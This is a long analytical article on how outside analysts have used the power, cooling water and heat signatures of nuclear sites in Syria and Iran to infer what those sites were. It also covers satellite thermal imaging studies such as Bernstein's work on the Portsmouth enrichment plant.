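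Oleson does not date the images, so the order of events is unclear. If the cooling station was visible before March, analysts saw the connection to the river and still were not sure the site was a reactor. If Syria laid the pipes only later that spring, as Hayden's account implies, the photographs had already convinced Israel that it was. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that American officials told reporters in April 2008 that they had no information that led them to conclude it was a reactor until the spring of 2007, which fits both versions.

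Albright and Brannan had something closer to a fair test of the pump station's value as a clue, because an older Google Earth picture of the area showed the tall building without the pump station. They wrote that without the pump station, the site's purpose would have been very difficult to interpret. A big square building in the desert could be many things, and the link to the river made a reactor much more plausible. But they already knew that Israel had bombed something in Syria, and newspapers had reported that the target was a reactor like North Korea's, so they were looking for a reactor near water. An analyst scanning the whole valley without those hints would have found many pump stations along the Euphrates, most of them for farms and towns.

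Hayden said that CIA analysts also considered a conventional power plant and a water treatment facility, and that neither fitted. He did not say why. A power plant would also take cooling water from a river, so the pipes alone could not rule one out, but it would need fuel deliveries and lines to carry its electricity away. A treatment plant would take in river water but would have no reason to return nearly all of it.

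The pipes may also have helped the CIA estimate when the reactor would start. A reactor cannot run at power without cooling water, so finished pipework suggests that start-up is getting closer. By late summer the CIA judged that al-Kibar could be nearing operation, although Hayden did not say how much this judgment depended on the cooling system.

### Syria's explanation

Syria denied that the building was a reactor. It told the IAEA in 2008 that the site was a missile-related military installation, and that it could not have been nuclear because the area lacked reliable electricity and large amounts of treated water. Syria said the pumps sent river water in stages to a civilian treatment plant about five kilometers to the east.

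In November 2010, the IAEA (2010) still could not exclude a non-nuclear use for the building, but wrote that its features and its connection to adequate pumping capacity were similar to what may be found at reactor sites. Six months later, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on evidence that included the building's dimensions, images of its interior after the bombing, and particles of processed uranium in samples from the site.

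The water system was an important part of the case. The IAEA found that the pumps could cool a 25 MWt reactor, that nothing connected them to the treatment plant before the bombing, and that a missile building would not need so much river water. It also found that, after the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe from the site's pump house to the treatment plant, which made the layout match Syria's story.

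These findings are not equally strong. Outsiders cannot check the first one because the IAEA did not publish the pumps' capacity. Even sufficient capacity would prove little, because a civilian waterworks could well have pumps of that size. At 0.6 cubic meters a second, the pumps would move about 52,000 cubic meters a day, enough for a city of 250,000 people using 200 liters each.

The return pipe is better evidence, because a cooling system returns nearly all the water it takes, while waterworks and irrigation schemes send water elsewhere to be used. A cooling system needs a large pipe into the building and another from the building to the river, downstream of the intake. A supply line for the treatment plant would not need the return pipe. Syria's decision to dismantle part of the return line makes an innocent purpose even less likely.

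Syria's argument about electricity was weak too. The inspectors had seen the pumps running and the buried high-voltage equipment, but the agency concluded only that the supply was "possibly sufficient" for the reactor. As at Tarmiya, inspectors who arrived after the main equipment was gone could learn a good deal from the utilities that had supplied it.

### Was the pump house the real supply?

Robert Kelley, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, made the most detailed criticism of the IAEA's reading. In *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*, Kelley (2015) argued that the river pump house was at best a secondary water supply and that the main one was the treatment plant in the desert, which Syria said the pumps were serving.

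Kelley starts with the engineering. The river pump house was about 60 meters below the building, and he saw no pond or reservoir along the route. If the electricity failed or someone sabotaged the pumps, cooling would stop at once and the reactor might melt down. The pumps would also push silt and debris from the unfiltered river water into the heat exchangers. The treatment plant had settling ponds and what looked like filtration buildings. It stood about 50 meters above the building, so water could flow down from its reservoirs for some time without power.

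He also relied on the order of construction. In a 2004 satellite image, the building was unfinished, but mature trees already surrounded the plant and there was a trace of a pipeline between the two. The plant drew its own water from the Euphrates through a separate five-kilometer pipeline, which the IAEA's diagram of the site left out. Its station on the river had a wall and guard houses, while the pump house nearest the suspected reactor had no fence, although it was only 25 meters from a public highway.

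Some of these points are sound. The plant was connected to al-Kibar before the bombing. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Construction at Syrian Site* (2008) compares images from August 2007 and January 2008 and finds that Syria's new trenches and pipes followed almost exactly the path of an older line. Kelley's observation that the plant had its own supply from the river also weakens Syria's explanation, though he did not use it that way. A plant with a working intake had no obvious need for a second set of pumps several kilometers away.

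The same images count against his main conclusion. The IAEA judged the older line to be a small pipe for treated water, an electrical connection, or both. If it had been wide enough to cool a reactor, Syria could have used it after the bombing to carry river water the other way, and would have had little need to lay a new large pipe along the same route. A small supply of treated water makes sense for a reactor, which needs clean water for uses such as its spent fuel pool. But a reactor does not need to purify 51,000 cubic meters a day of cooling water that goes back into the river.

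The safety argument is weaker than it first appears. Albright and Brannan had reported a reserve tank under the building, which would not show in the satellite images Kelley used. A reactor also needs less cooling water after it shuts down. Within a few hours, the heat from its fuel falls to about 1 percent of full power, or 250 kilowatts at al-Kibar. At that rate, the hundreds of tons of graphite in the core would warm by a few degrees an hour if the heat spread evenly. A loss of pumping would have been serious, but it would not have caused an immediate meltdown.

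Riverside power stations commonly run river water through their condensers after little more than screening. Silt would have made the heat exchangers at al-Kibar harder to maintain, and Kelley may be right that the design was poor, but poor engineering is only weak evidence that the building was not a reactor. Syria had also accepted a low outlet for slightly radioactive gas, which led Acton to wonder what other safety compromises it had made.

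Analysts also disagreed about the lack of security. Kelley found it strange that a facility so important to a strategic site was open to anyone on the road. Oleson considers the absence of guards and air defenses part of the deception, since they would have drawn attention to the building. Tarmiya also lacked visible defenses, though for a different reason, so their absence is weak evidence of what a site does.

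Kelley also used the treatment plant as a clue to other secret facilities. He searched Syria's rivers and cities for similar plants and found only one, near a salt mine at Tibni, about ten kilometers from the first plant's river station. He suggested that the mine might hold debris from the bombing or even another hidden facility. The two plants could equally have been built from a water authority's standard design. The mature trees also fit this explanation, because Syria could have used a plant that already existed when it chose the site. Kelley had sent his analysis to the IAEA in 2010, and the agency replied that it was not convinced.

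Kelley mistakenly wrote that US intelligence had judged the building to be a reactor only "with low confidence". In their briefing of April 2008, American officials expressed high confidence that it was a reactor under construction and medium confidence that North Korea had helped to build it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. They were less confident that the reactor was for a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. Kelley seems to have mistaken their doubt about the reactor's purpose for doubt that it was a reactor. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, called the building a covert nuclear reactor without qualification.

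### The excavation of 2026

Kelley had proposed that an international team of experts examine the site if it ever passed into safe hands. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government gave the IAEA access. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025), the agency's first results, reported in September 2025, showed uranium from human activity in samples from locations related to the reactor. These results had little bearing on the cooling system.

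Syria then began digging up the site in coordination with the IAEA. Inspectors visited on 29 August 2026 to follow the work, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026), an Associated Press story based on the agency's confidential report. The agency reported that the digging had exposed cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor."

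The pipes alone would not justify a stronger phrase than "consistent with", but the fuel leaves much less room for doubt. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reported that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a separate site that Syria had disclosed in July. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste. Syria had made the fuel in its own plant. The IAEA also confirmed its earlier assessment that the reactor was gas-cooled and used graphite.

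The agency's governing board closed the case on 9 September. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, noted that the new report still called the bombed building "very likely" a reactor, but also listed a reactor under construction among the facilities that Syria had failed to declare. The finding supports the agency's view that the site had a reactor's cooling system, but the press accounts do not identify which pipes the excavation uncovered. Their diameters would show whether the water was to come from the river pump house, as the IAEA thought, or from Kelley's treatment plant in the desert.

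## Iran's low-power enrichment halls

Iran secretly built two plants to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The larger, near Natanz in central Iran, became public in 2002, and the smaller, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, in 2009. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation and al-Kibar needed a river, but the thousands of centrifuges at Natanz probably ran on 5 megawatts or less. The main accounts of how outsiders found the two plants do not mention power or cooling. The power supply became important once the locations were public, because attackers could cut it and analysts could check whether Iran had restored it.

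### Where the electricity goes

A centrifuge motor uses the most power while it brings the rotor up to speed. After that it only has to overcome friction, which is slight because the rotor spins in a vacuum. The P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge on which Iran based some of its own, needs 200 watts, according to *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007). Its rotor is about a meter long and turns roughly 1,000 times a second, and the rotor wall moves at 500 meters a second, faster than sound.

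The centrifuge motors need current that alternates faster than the grid's 50 times a second. Frequency converters supply it and lose some energy as heat. Vacuum pumps keep air out of the centrifuges and pipes. Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, so operators warm it to feed it in as a gas and chill it to collect it afterwards. Air conditioning removes the heat from all this equipment and keeps the hall at a steady temperature.

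The halls use little power, but a sudden outage can damage the centrifuges. Each kilogram of rotor wall moving at 500 meters a second stores 125 kilojoules, about the energy released by 30 grams of TNT. Rotors vibrate strongly at certain speeds and have to pass through them while slowing down. Operators normally control this slowdown, but a power cut can leave thousands of machines slowing down without control at once. A rotor that breaks can damage others in its cascade, the group of centrifuges that pass gas to one another. A centrifuge plant therefore needs much better backup power than most buildings that use as much electricity.

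### How much Natanz and Fordow used

Outsiders can estimate each plant's electric load by multiplying the number of centrifuges by the power each one needs. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso counted more than 18,400 installed centrifuges in the underground hall at Natanz in June 2025, and about 700 in a pilot plant above ground.

Albright's organization, the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Iran's three declared plants had about 22,000 machines in total, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet based in London. Subtracting the machines at the other two plants leaves about 2,900 for Fordow, but the total is rounded, so this figure could be off by several hundred.

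At 200 watts each, the underground machines at Natanz would need 3.7 megawatts:

18,400 × 200 W = 3,680,000 W

Habib's article also supports a lower estimate of the power each centrifuge draws. A P-2 does about 5 SWU a year, so at 200 watts it would use about 1,750 kilowatt-hours a year, or 350 per SWU. But Habib cites a general figure of about 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU for centrifuges, which would mean only 57 watts per machine. At the 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU that recent commercial plants need, each machine would draw about 26 watts.

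| Assumption | Natanz, underground (18,400) | Natanz, pilot plant (700) | Fordow (about 2,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W per machine | 3.7 MW | 0.14 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 5 SWU per machine, 100 kWh per SWU | 1.1 MW | 0.04 MW | 0.17 MW |
| 5 SWU per machine, 45 kWh per SWU | 0.5 MW | 0.02 MW | 0.07 MW |

The bottom row is the least likely, because it assumes that Iran's machines were as efficient as the best commercial ones. The top row may be too low for the whole site, since Habib treats the 200 watts per machine as motor power. Cooling the underground hall could add about another megawatt, because chillers use roughly one unit of electricity to move three or four units of heat. Some machines were also idle. According to Free Malaysia Today's *IAEA chief says most machines at Iran’s top nuclear site likely destroyed* (2025), roughly 15,000 were operating, which lowers the top row from 3.7 megawatts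 to 3.0. A range of 0.5 to 5 megawatts covers most of this uncertainty.

Many ordinary businesses fall within that range. A large shopping center with 100,000 square meters of floor space that uses a typical 200 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year draws about 2.3 megawatts on average. By the highest estimate in the table, Fordow used about as much power as a few large supermarkets.

Two-thirds of Iran's centrifuges were advanced models. If the same was true at Natanz and each advanced centrifuge did 5 SWU a year, these alone could do about 60,000 SWU a year, enough for twelve bombs if Iran chose to use them that way. Iraq's Tarmiya plant was designed to make enough uranium for only one or two bombs, but its substation could deliver at least 35 times as much power as Natanz needed.

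### What showed above ground

Iran put the main centrifuge hall at Natanz underground but left much of the equipment that served it on the surface. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) lists a substation, a main power supply building, an emergency supply and backup generators. Two more buildings held the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning equipment, including 24 chillers, according to a post by Albright quoted in Israel Hayom (2025).

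The number of chillers provides a rough check on the estimated load. If the chillers shared 3.7 megawatts of heat equally, each would remove about 150 kilowatts, an ordinary capacity for an office building's chiller. Larger units would mean that Iran had installed spare capacity or that the site gave off more heat than estimated. An analyst who saw only the chillers and the substation could not have distinguished Natanz from a factory that needed clean, cool air.

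Fordow had less on the surface, and studies of satellite images have concentrated on its ventilation. If air alone carried away 0.6 megawatts of heat, warming by 10 °C, the fans would have to move about 50 cubic meters of air a second. Albright and his colleagues traced a ventilation shaft above the halls and a second service structure on the other side of the ridge. Like the trenches for al-Kibar's pipes, the second structure was easiest to see during construction. It was visible only briefly in late 2009, while Iran was installing it, before workers covered it with earth.

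### How outsiders found the two plants

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named Natanz as a secret nuclear site in August 2002. That December, Albright's institute published satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant. Habib cited Natanz as a case where searchers first needed a tip about where to look. A plant with 1,000 P-2 machines, enough for about one bomb a year, would draw 200 kilowatts and cover about 500 square meters, slightly more than a basketball court.

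It is still unclear where the opposition group got its information, though some specialists suspect a foreign intelligence service supplied it. That service might have had evidence about the electricity supply. But Natanz was a very large construction site in the desert, with halls big enough for tens of thousands of centrifuges, and the excavation was much easier to see than an electrical load of a few megawatts.

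Fordow began in the early 2000s as part of the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons program. Albright and Faragasso wrote that Iran meant to make weapons-grade uranium there from material that Natanz had already enriched to less than 5 percent. Natanz, the larger plant, would therefore have done most of the separative work and used most of the electricity. Western intelligence agencies discovered Fordow several years later, and Western leaders announced it in September 2009. Public accounts do not credit a power cable or ventilation shaft with the discovery, but either could have helped, since the agencies have not published all their evidence.

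Once inside, inspectors learned more from the equipment than they could have from the power supply. They reported pipework and feed stations suited to making weapons-grade uranium. By their next visit, Iran had removed this equipment and said that the ceiling needed repainting. The same centrifuges can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material, and they use nearly the same amount of electricity either way.

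Habib examined whether sensors could detect the motors themselves. The motors' current alternates thousands of times a second and produces a weak magnetic field, which must be distinguished from natural noise, mostly from lightning. Habib calculated that sensors could detect a plant of 1,000 machines from one to two kilometers away if nothing shielded the motors. Because the field weakens with the cube of the distance and the motors are not synchronized, a plant with ten times as many machines would be detectable only about one and a half times as far away. A centimeter of aluminum around each motor would cut the range for 1,000 machines to about 150 meters at most. Five centimeters, close to the thickness of tubes that North Korea ordered for its centrifuges, would cut it to less than 10 meters.

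Electrical noise on the power lines was no more promising as a sign of centrifuges. Habib ran a small motor at 400 cycles a second from a frequency converter and measured the mains supply about 60 centimeters away. Noise rose across a wide band, but no distinct signal appeared at that frequency. The test used one motor of less than a kilowatt, so it does not rule out a detectable signal from thousands of motors. But many ordinary factories also use frequency converters, so a general rise in noise would not distinguish a centrifuge plant from them.

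### The textile mill at Hasaka

Power lines also came up in a false alarm. In 2011, some people at the IAEA suspected that Syria had built a large factory at Hasaka, in its northeast, to hold centrifuges. Lewis concluded in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011) that the building was almost certainly a textile factory by then. One of his students had found two Arabic articles saying that the Hasaka Spinning Company dated from 1976, had imported machines from East Germany in 1983 and had gone through a major modernization between 2001 and 2008.

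A reader of the blog pointed out that the site had no visible high-voltage lines, although either a textile factory or a centrifuge plant would need them. Lewis wondered whether Syria had buried the lines, which he thought would be "an excellent sign of concealment and deception."

The missing lines could not settle the question. If both kinds of plant needed them, their absence was equally puzzling for both. Burying the lines would have been only weak evidence of secrecy, as it was at Tarmiya.

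It is also doubtful that either plant needed high-voltage lines. Spinning cotton takes roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of yarn, so a mill that makes 10,000 tonnes a year uses about 4 megawatts, close to the upper estimate for the motors at Natanz. At 20 kilovolts, a common voltage for local distribution, 4 megawatts requires about 115 amperes. An ordinary line on small poles can carry that current and is much harder to see from space than a row of pylons.

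A spinning mill resembles an enrichment plant in more than the size of its electrical load. It is a wide, low building with thousands of small spindles turning at high speed, and it needs air conditioning because cotton yarn breaks if the air is too dry. Power and cooling were therefore especially poor ways to tell the two apart. The company's history was better evidence, but it did not fully answer the allegation, which was about what Syria had first intended the building to be. Lewis had heard hints about the source of the suspicion but did not publish them, and he left the original purpose open.

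### The supply as a weak point

Finding a centrifuge plant by its electricity use is difficult, but damaging a known one by cutting its power is much easier. On 11 April 2021, the day after Iran started up new centrifuges at Natanz, the underground plant lost power. Iran called it sabotage and blamed Israel, which did not officially claim responsibility. The New York Times, citing intelligence officials, reported that an explosion had destroyed the protected internal power system that supplied the centrifuges.

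Iran's foreign ministry said the damage affected the oldest type of centrifuge, while the head of parliament's research center spoke of damage to thousands of machines. Iran recovered from the loss. Within a week it began enriching uranium to 60 percent in the pilot plant above ground, and four years later the underground hall was full of both old and newer models.

Israel openly attacked the power supply on 13 June 2025, at the start of a 12-day war. Its aircraft destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant, along with the substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators. The grid connection and the backups were on the same site, so one series of strikes could disable them all.

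The IAEA had no inspectors in the hall, so it had to infer what had happened to the centrifuges. On 16 June its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the loss of power "may have damaged" them. The BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025) reports that he said later that day that they had "in great probability" been severely damaged, if not destroyed. At that point the agency had seen no sign of a direct attack on the hall, so it based this assessment on the power cut alone.

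The inference was reasonable, but bombing prevented a clean test of it. Within days the IAEA found signs in satellite images that weapons had also hit the underground halls. Albright and Faragasso described an image from 14 June that showed two or three small craters above the halls, of a kind that penetrating weapons leave. On 22 June the United States dropped at least two very large penetrating bombs on the hall. An inspector who found broken rotors there now might struggle to tell which ones the power cut had destroyed and which ones the bombs had destroyed.

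American bombers struck Fordow the same day. Their 12 bombs left two groups of three holes, one at the ventilation shaft and the other at the service structure that Iran had covered in 2009. Albright and Faragasso compared the holes with Iranian plans that Israel had captured and with old construction images, and concluded that the attack's planners had aimed at these points because they offered an easier path to the halls. Iran seems to have recognized the danger, since it had reinforced Fordow's ventilation shafts with concrete pads before the attack (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025, *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*).

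### The sites since the strikes

After the war, power and cooling equipment became one of the better ways to judge whether Natanz was running. In October 2025, Rodgers reported in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that Iran had not replaced the transformers and generators it had lost. By then Iran had also moved the chillers out of their buildings and scattered them around the site. Albright had first counted 24, but Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso reported at least 19 that November in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. They thought Iran wanted to protect the chillers from another attack, and took their removal as proof that the halls were not operating.

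That conclusion is strong for the plant as a whole, because a hall with thousands of working centrifuges needs cooling and nobody would disconnect nearly all the chillers while it was running. The conclusion is weaker for a small part of the plant, because mobile generators and portable coolers could support a few hundred machines, though the bomb damage makes even that unlikely. Albright and colleagues judged that Iran would have to repair or rebuild Fordow's ventilation system before it could use the site again.

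Natanz was attacked again in the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Associated Press' *Satellite images show damage to Iran's Natanz nuclear facility* describes new damage that March to personnel buildings and the underground plant's vehicle entrances. In July, Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, the site of Iran's main uranium conversion plant. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites* (2026) reported that, as of 19 November, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the facilities bombed in June 2025.

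Attention has shifted to Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers from Natanz, where Iran has been digging tunnels since 2020. Iran said at the outset that the tunnels would hold a centrifuge assembly plant to replace one at Natanz that a fire had wrecked. CP24's *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* (2026) notes that neither war's airstrikes targeted the tunnels. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time.

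Analysts have used the mountain's utilities to assess what Iran could do inside it. A July 2024 analysis by Albright's institute, as summarized by the Noon Post, described a probable ventilation shaft near the eastern entrances and power lines that became buried cables near the site. In February 2026, The Jerusalem Post quoted the institute as saying it "seems doubtful" whether one probable shaft and those lines could support uranium enrichment in the tunnels.

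The doubt makes sense for a plant that would replace Natanz but is less reassuring about a small one, since almost any industrial power line can carry the 200 kilowatts that 1,000 P-2 machines need. Habib calculated that a plant starting with reactor-grade uranium could make enough uranium for one bomb a year with about 300 such machines, which would draw 60 kilowatts. Before the 2025 war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, on which it had already done most of the separative work needed for weapons. Iran could also add a shaft or a cable later, so the institute's assessment could quickly become outdated.

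In *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, Norman, Peled and Ward (2026) reported in July that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after June 2025. Power and cooling can't be used to test this claim, because centrifuges in storage use no electricity and give off no heat. A second, older tunnel complex nearby has recently gained alcoves at one entrance, which Albright and colleagues said could house utilities, among many other things.

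Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 war, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the attacks began. That November the agency still did not know its exact location. Albright and colleagues placed it in the tunnels under a nearby mountain, where Iran had cleared one entrance, rerouted its road and put up thick barriers against missiles. Those changes suggest that something valuable is inside, but they do not show whether it is a centrifuge hall or a store of enriched uranium. A year later the IAEA had still not inspected the plant and was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

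The newest suspected site is a set of tunnels near Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reported on 27 November that images showed at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. Albright's institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site could be a missile base. An underground missile base also needs electricity and fresh air, so a power line and a ventilation shaft at Behjatabad would not show which kind of site it is.

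## Detecting heat from satellites

Analysts can use satellites with thermal sensors to look for warm roofs and warm water, which suggest that a plant is running. The US government's Landsat satellites have measured surface temperatures since the 1980s, and researchers have used their images to study enrichment plants and reactors. The images have worked best for very large diffusion plants and for warm water entering a river or pond, and poorly for smaller buildings. A roof that looks cold is weak evidence that a reactor is off.

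### From radiation to temperature

All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. Landsat's thermal sensors record it at wavelengths of roughly 10 to 12 micrometers, about twenty times longer than those of visible light. Objects at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly near these wavelengths. In his study of the Portsmouth diffusion plant, Bernstein gives the conversion for Landsat-5:

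1. The sensor stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number, DN, from 0 to 255.
2. The analyst converts this number to radiance, R, a measure of how much power reaches the sensor from that patch of ground: R = 0.1238 + 0.00561 × DN.
3. A second formula converts radiance to a temperature in kelvins: T = 1260.56 / ln(60.776/R + 1).
4. The analyst then corrects for how well the surface radiates and for the air between the ground and the satellite.

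A pixel value of 120, for example, gives a radiance of 0.797 and a temperature of 290 kelvins, or about 17 °C. A value of 121 gives a temperature half a degree higher, which is the smallest difference Landsat-5 can record.

The correction for the surface depends on emissivity, the radiation a surface gives off as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. Concrete, gravel and brick have emissivities of around 0.9, while that of bare metal can be far lower. A roof with a low emissivity looks colder than it is. According to Bernstein, a 5 percent error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by 2 to 3 °C.

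Humid or hazy air absorbs some of the thermal radiation and adds some of its own, and thick cloud blocks it. If the air is the same over the whole scene, its effect largely cancels out when the analyst compares a building with the ground around it. Most studies therefore report how much warmer a roof is than its surroundings rather than its absolute temperature.

Wind and sun change the real temperature of the roof. Bernstein calculated that a steady wind of 6.7 meters a second could cool the roofs at Portsmouth by about 15 °C. Sunshine could warm them by 10 to 15 °C compared with their surroundings, because a hollow building cannot pass heat into the earth as the ground does. Night images avoid the sun's effect, but then the analyst has no visible-light picture from the same moment to show where the buildings are.

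### Pixel size and the newer sensors

Each pixel records the average radiation from everything inside it, so a small warm roof blends with the cooler ground around it. The table shows the size of this effect for a building 47 meters square, about the size of the reactor buildings at al-Kibar and Yongbyon. It assumes the roof is 10 °C warmer than the ground and, for Landsat, that the whole roof falls inside one pixel.

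| Sensor | Pixel width | How the roof fits the pixels | How much warmer the pixel looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 | 120 m | fills 15% of one | 1.5 °C |
| Landsat-8 and Landsat-9 | 100 m | fills 22% of one | 2.2 °C |
| Landsat-7 | 60 m | fills 61% of one | 6 °C |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | covers about 180 | 10 °C |

The Landsat figures are best cases, because a building that straddles two pixels splits its heat between them. The free thermal images also became coarser after Landsat-7, because the newer Landsats have larger thermal pixels.

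The large improvement came from SatVu, a private company in London. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, was launched in June 2023 and worked until that December, according to eoPortal's catalogue entry *HotSat / SatVu*. HotSat-2 followed in March 2026 and began commercial service on 29 June. SatNews (2026), a trade publication, reported that the satellite takes still images and videos of up to a minute, by day and by night. SatVu wants ten or more satellites within two to three years, which it says could observe an important site up to 20 times a day. None of the first three HotSat-2 images SatVu published was of a nuclear site. One, described in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), shows a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced that the plant had produced its first fuel from domestic crude.

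HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of roughly 3 to 5 micrometers, which limits what it can measure. By Planck's law, the formula for the radiation of a perfect emitter, a surface at 27 °C emits about a thirteenth as much radiation at 4 micrometers as at 11. Sunlight is also much stronger at 4 micrometers. If the surface reflects a tenth of the midday sunlight, the reflection at 4 micrometers is almost half as strong as the surface's own radiation. An analyst who mistook the reflection for heat would overestimate the temperature by about 9 °C. At 11 micrometers, the reflection is less than a thousandth as strong as the surface's own radiation.

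A daytime mid-wave image can therefore show hot equipment clearly, but it cannot give a reliable temperature for a slightly warm roof without further correction. Night images avoid the reflected sunlight. Cold weather is still a problem because a surface at −10 °C gives off less than a fifth as much radiation at 4 micrometers as one at 27 °C.

Thermal sensors of either type measure only the temperature of an outer surface, such as a roof or the top layer of a lake. They do not measure how much heat a plant gives off.

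### The Portsmouth study

Bernstein searched an archive for Landsat-5 images of Portsmouth taken from 1988 to 1998 and found about 200. He excluded those with corrupted data, no preview or more than 20 percent cloud cover, which left 50. He analyzed two of them, from 16 February 1991 and 12 March 1994.

The plant's three main buildings were ideal subjects. Each had a roof of 11 to 13 hectares, so even Landsat-5's coarse pixels covered it eight or nine times. Bernstein first calculated how warm the roofs should be, by setting the heat that passes up through a roof equal to the heat it loses to the air and by radiation:

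K × (T_inside − T_roof) / thickness = C × (T_roof − T_air) + ε × σ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

Here K is how well the roof conducts heat, C is how readily still air carries heat away, ε is emissivity and σ is a physical constant. Temperatures in the last term must be in kelvins. Bernstein assumed a temperature of 60 °C under the ceiling, based partly on what plant officials told him. With outside air at 4 °C, the roof should settle at about 18 °C, or 14 °C above the air. On a summer day of 35 °C, the difference shrinks to 6 °C. He concluded that the machines inside should warm the roofs by at least 5 °C and typically by 10 to 15 °C or more, several times the smallest difference Landsat could detect.

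The same figures imply that about 210 watts passed through each square meter of roof, or about 80 megawatts for all three buildings. That is less than 4 percent of the plant's heat at full capacity. Nearly all the rest left through cooling towers and roof vents.

In the images, the roofs were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the scene average in 1991 and 18 to 22 °C warmer in 1994. The 1991 image was taken on a cold, breezy day, and wind blurred the warm areas. The exact differences are uncertain because Bernstein assumed an emissivity of 0.9 for the roofs and 1 for the scene as a whole. With the same emissivity for both, the roofs still stand out, but by only about 5 °C in 1991 and 10 to 14 °C in 1994.

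How much of that warmth came from the machines is harder to determine. Bernstein acknowledged that he had no image of the plant shut down, and that even an idle building would look warmer than the ground on a sunny morning. His closest comparison was the building used for the last steps of enrichment to weapons grade. By 1994 the plant made only reactor fuel, and operators had switched off 85 to 90 percent of that building's stages. Its roof was then 4 °C cooler than the busiest building's, compared with less than 1 °C cooler in 1991.

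The change was in the right direction, but Bernstein did not treat it as proof. Blending at the edges of the building could account for 2 °C of it, and a small difference in emissivity for the rest. The nearly idle building was still about 18 °C warmer than the scene average. A single daytime image of a warm roof is therefore weaker evidence of operation than Bernstein's summary suggests. A series of images showing the roof cooling or warming would be much stronger evidence.

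He concluded that thermal images could prompt an inspection, help inspectors prepare for one or reduce how often they needed to visit, but could not be a "robust stand-alone monitoring tool". Five to ten clear images a year would be enough to detect a major change at a diffusion plant, since restarting part of one takes months. He also wanted inspectors to measure the emissivity of the roofs from time to time, which requires access to the site.

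Only five plants in the world were large and hot enough for the method in 2001, and the three in the United States and France have since closed. Bernstein estimated that the method would work on centrifuge plants if pixels were about half as wide as Landsat-7's, so that about ten could cover a hall. HotSat-2's pixels are easily small enough. About 40 of them would cover a hall of 500 square meters, which is enough space for 1,000 of the P-2 centrifuges described earlier.

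Even with smaller pixels, the roof's heat could be hard to detect. Those centrifuges would give off about 400 watts per square meter of floor, compared with about 6,000 per square meter of roof at Portsmouth, and air conditioning would remove most of that heat. An observer would do better to look for the outdoor units that release it. 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, used ordinary visible-light images to identify six possible heat exchangers beside a suspected new enrichment hall at Yongbyon (*Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center*, 2025).

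### Plumes, warm water and Jinkouhe

A reactor or diffusion plant sends most of its heat into water or steam, and both can be easier to see than a warm roof. In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) studied declassified pictures from American spy satellites to test what the commercial satellites of their day could see. They concluded that images with one-meter pixels would show vapor inside and downwind of large cooling towers at a working reactor. Detecting this vapor doesn't require a thermal sensor. They also cited earlier work in which Landsat-5 detected warm water flowing from reactors into lakes and rivers.

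Zhang and von Hippel wanted to check whether countries that had promised to shut their plants had done so. An observer checking this already knows where the plant is and how it is cooled, and only has to see whether the plume or warm water has gone. NASA's *Landsat 5 images of Chernobyl* shows this kind of change in the power station's cooling pond, which was warmer than the neighboring river before the April 1986 accident but not afterward.

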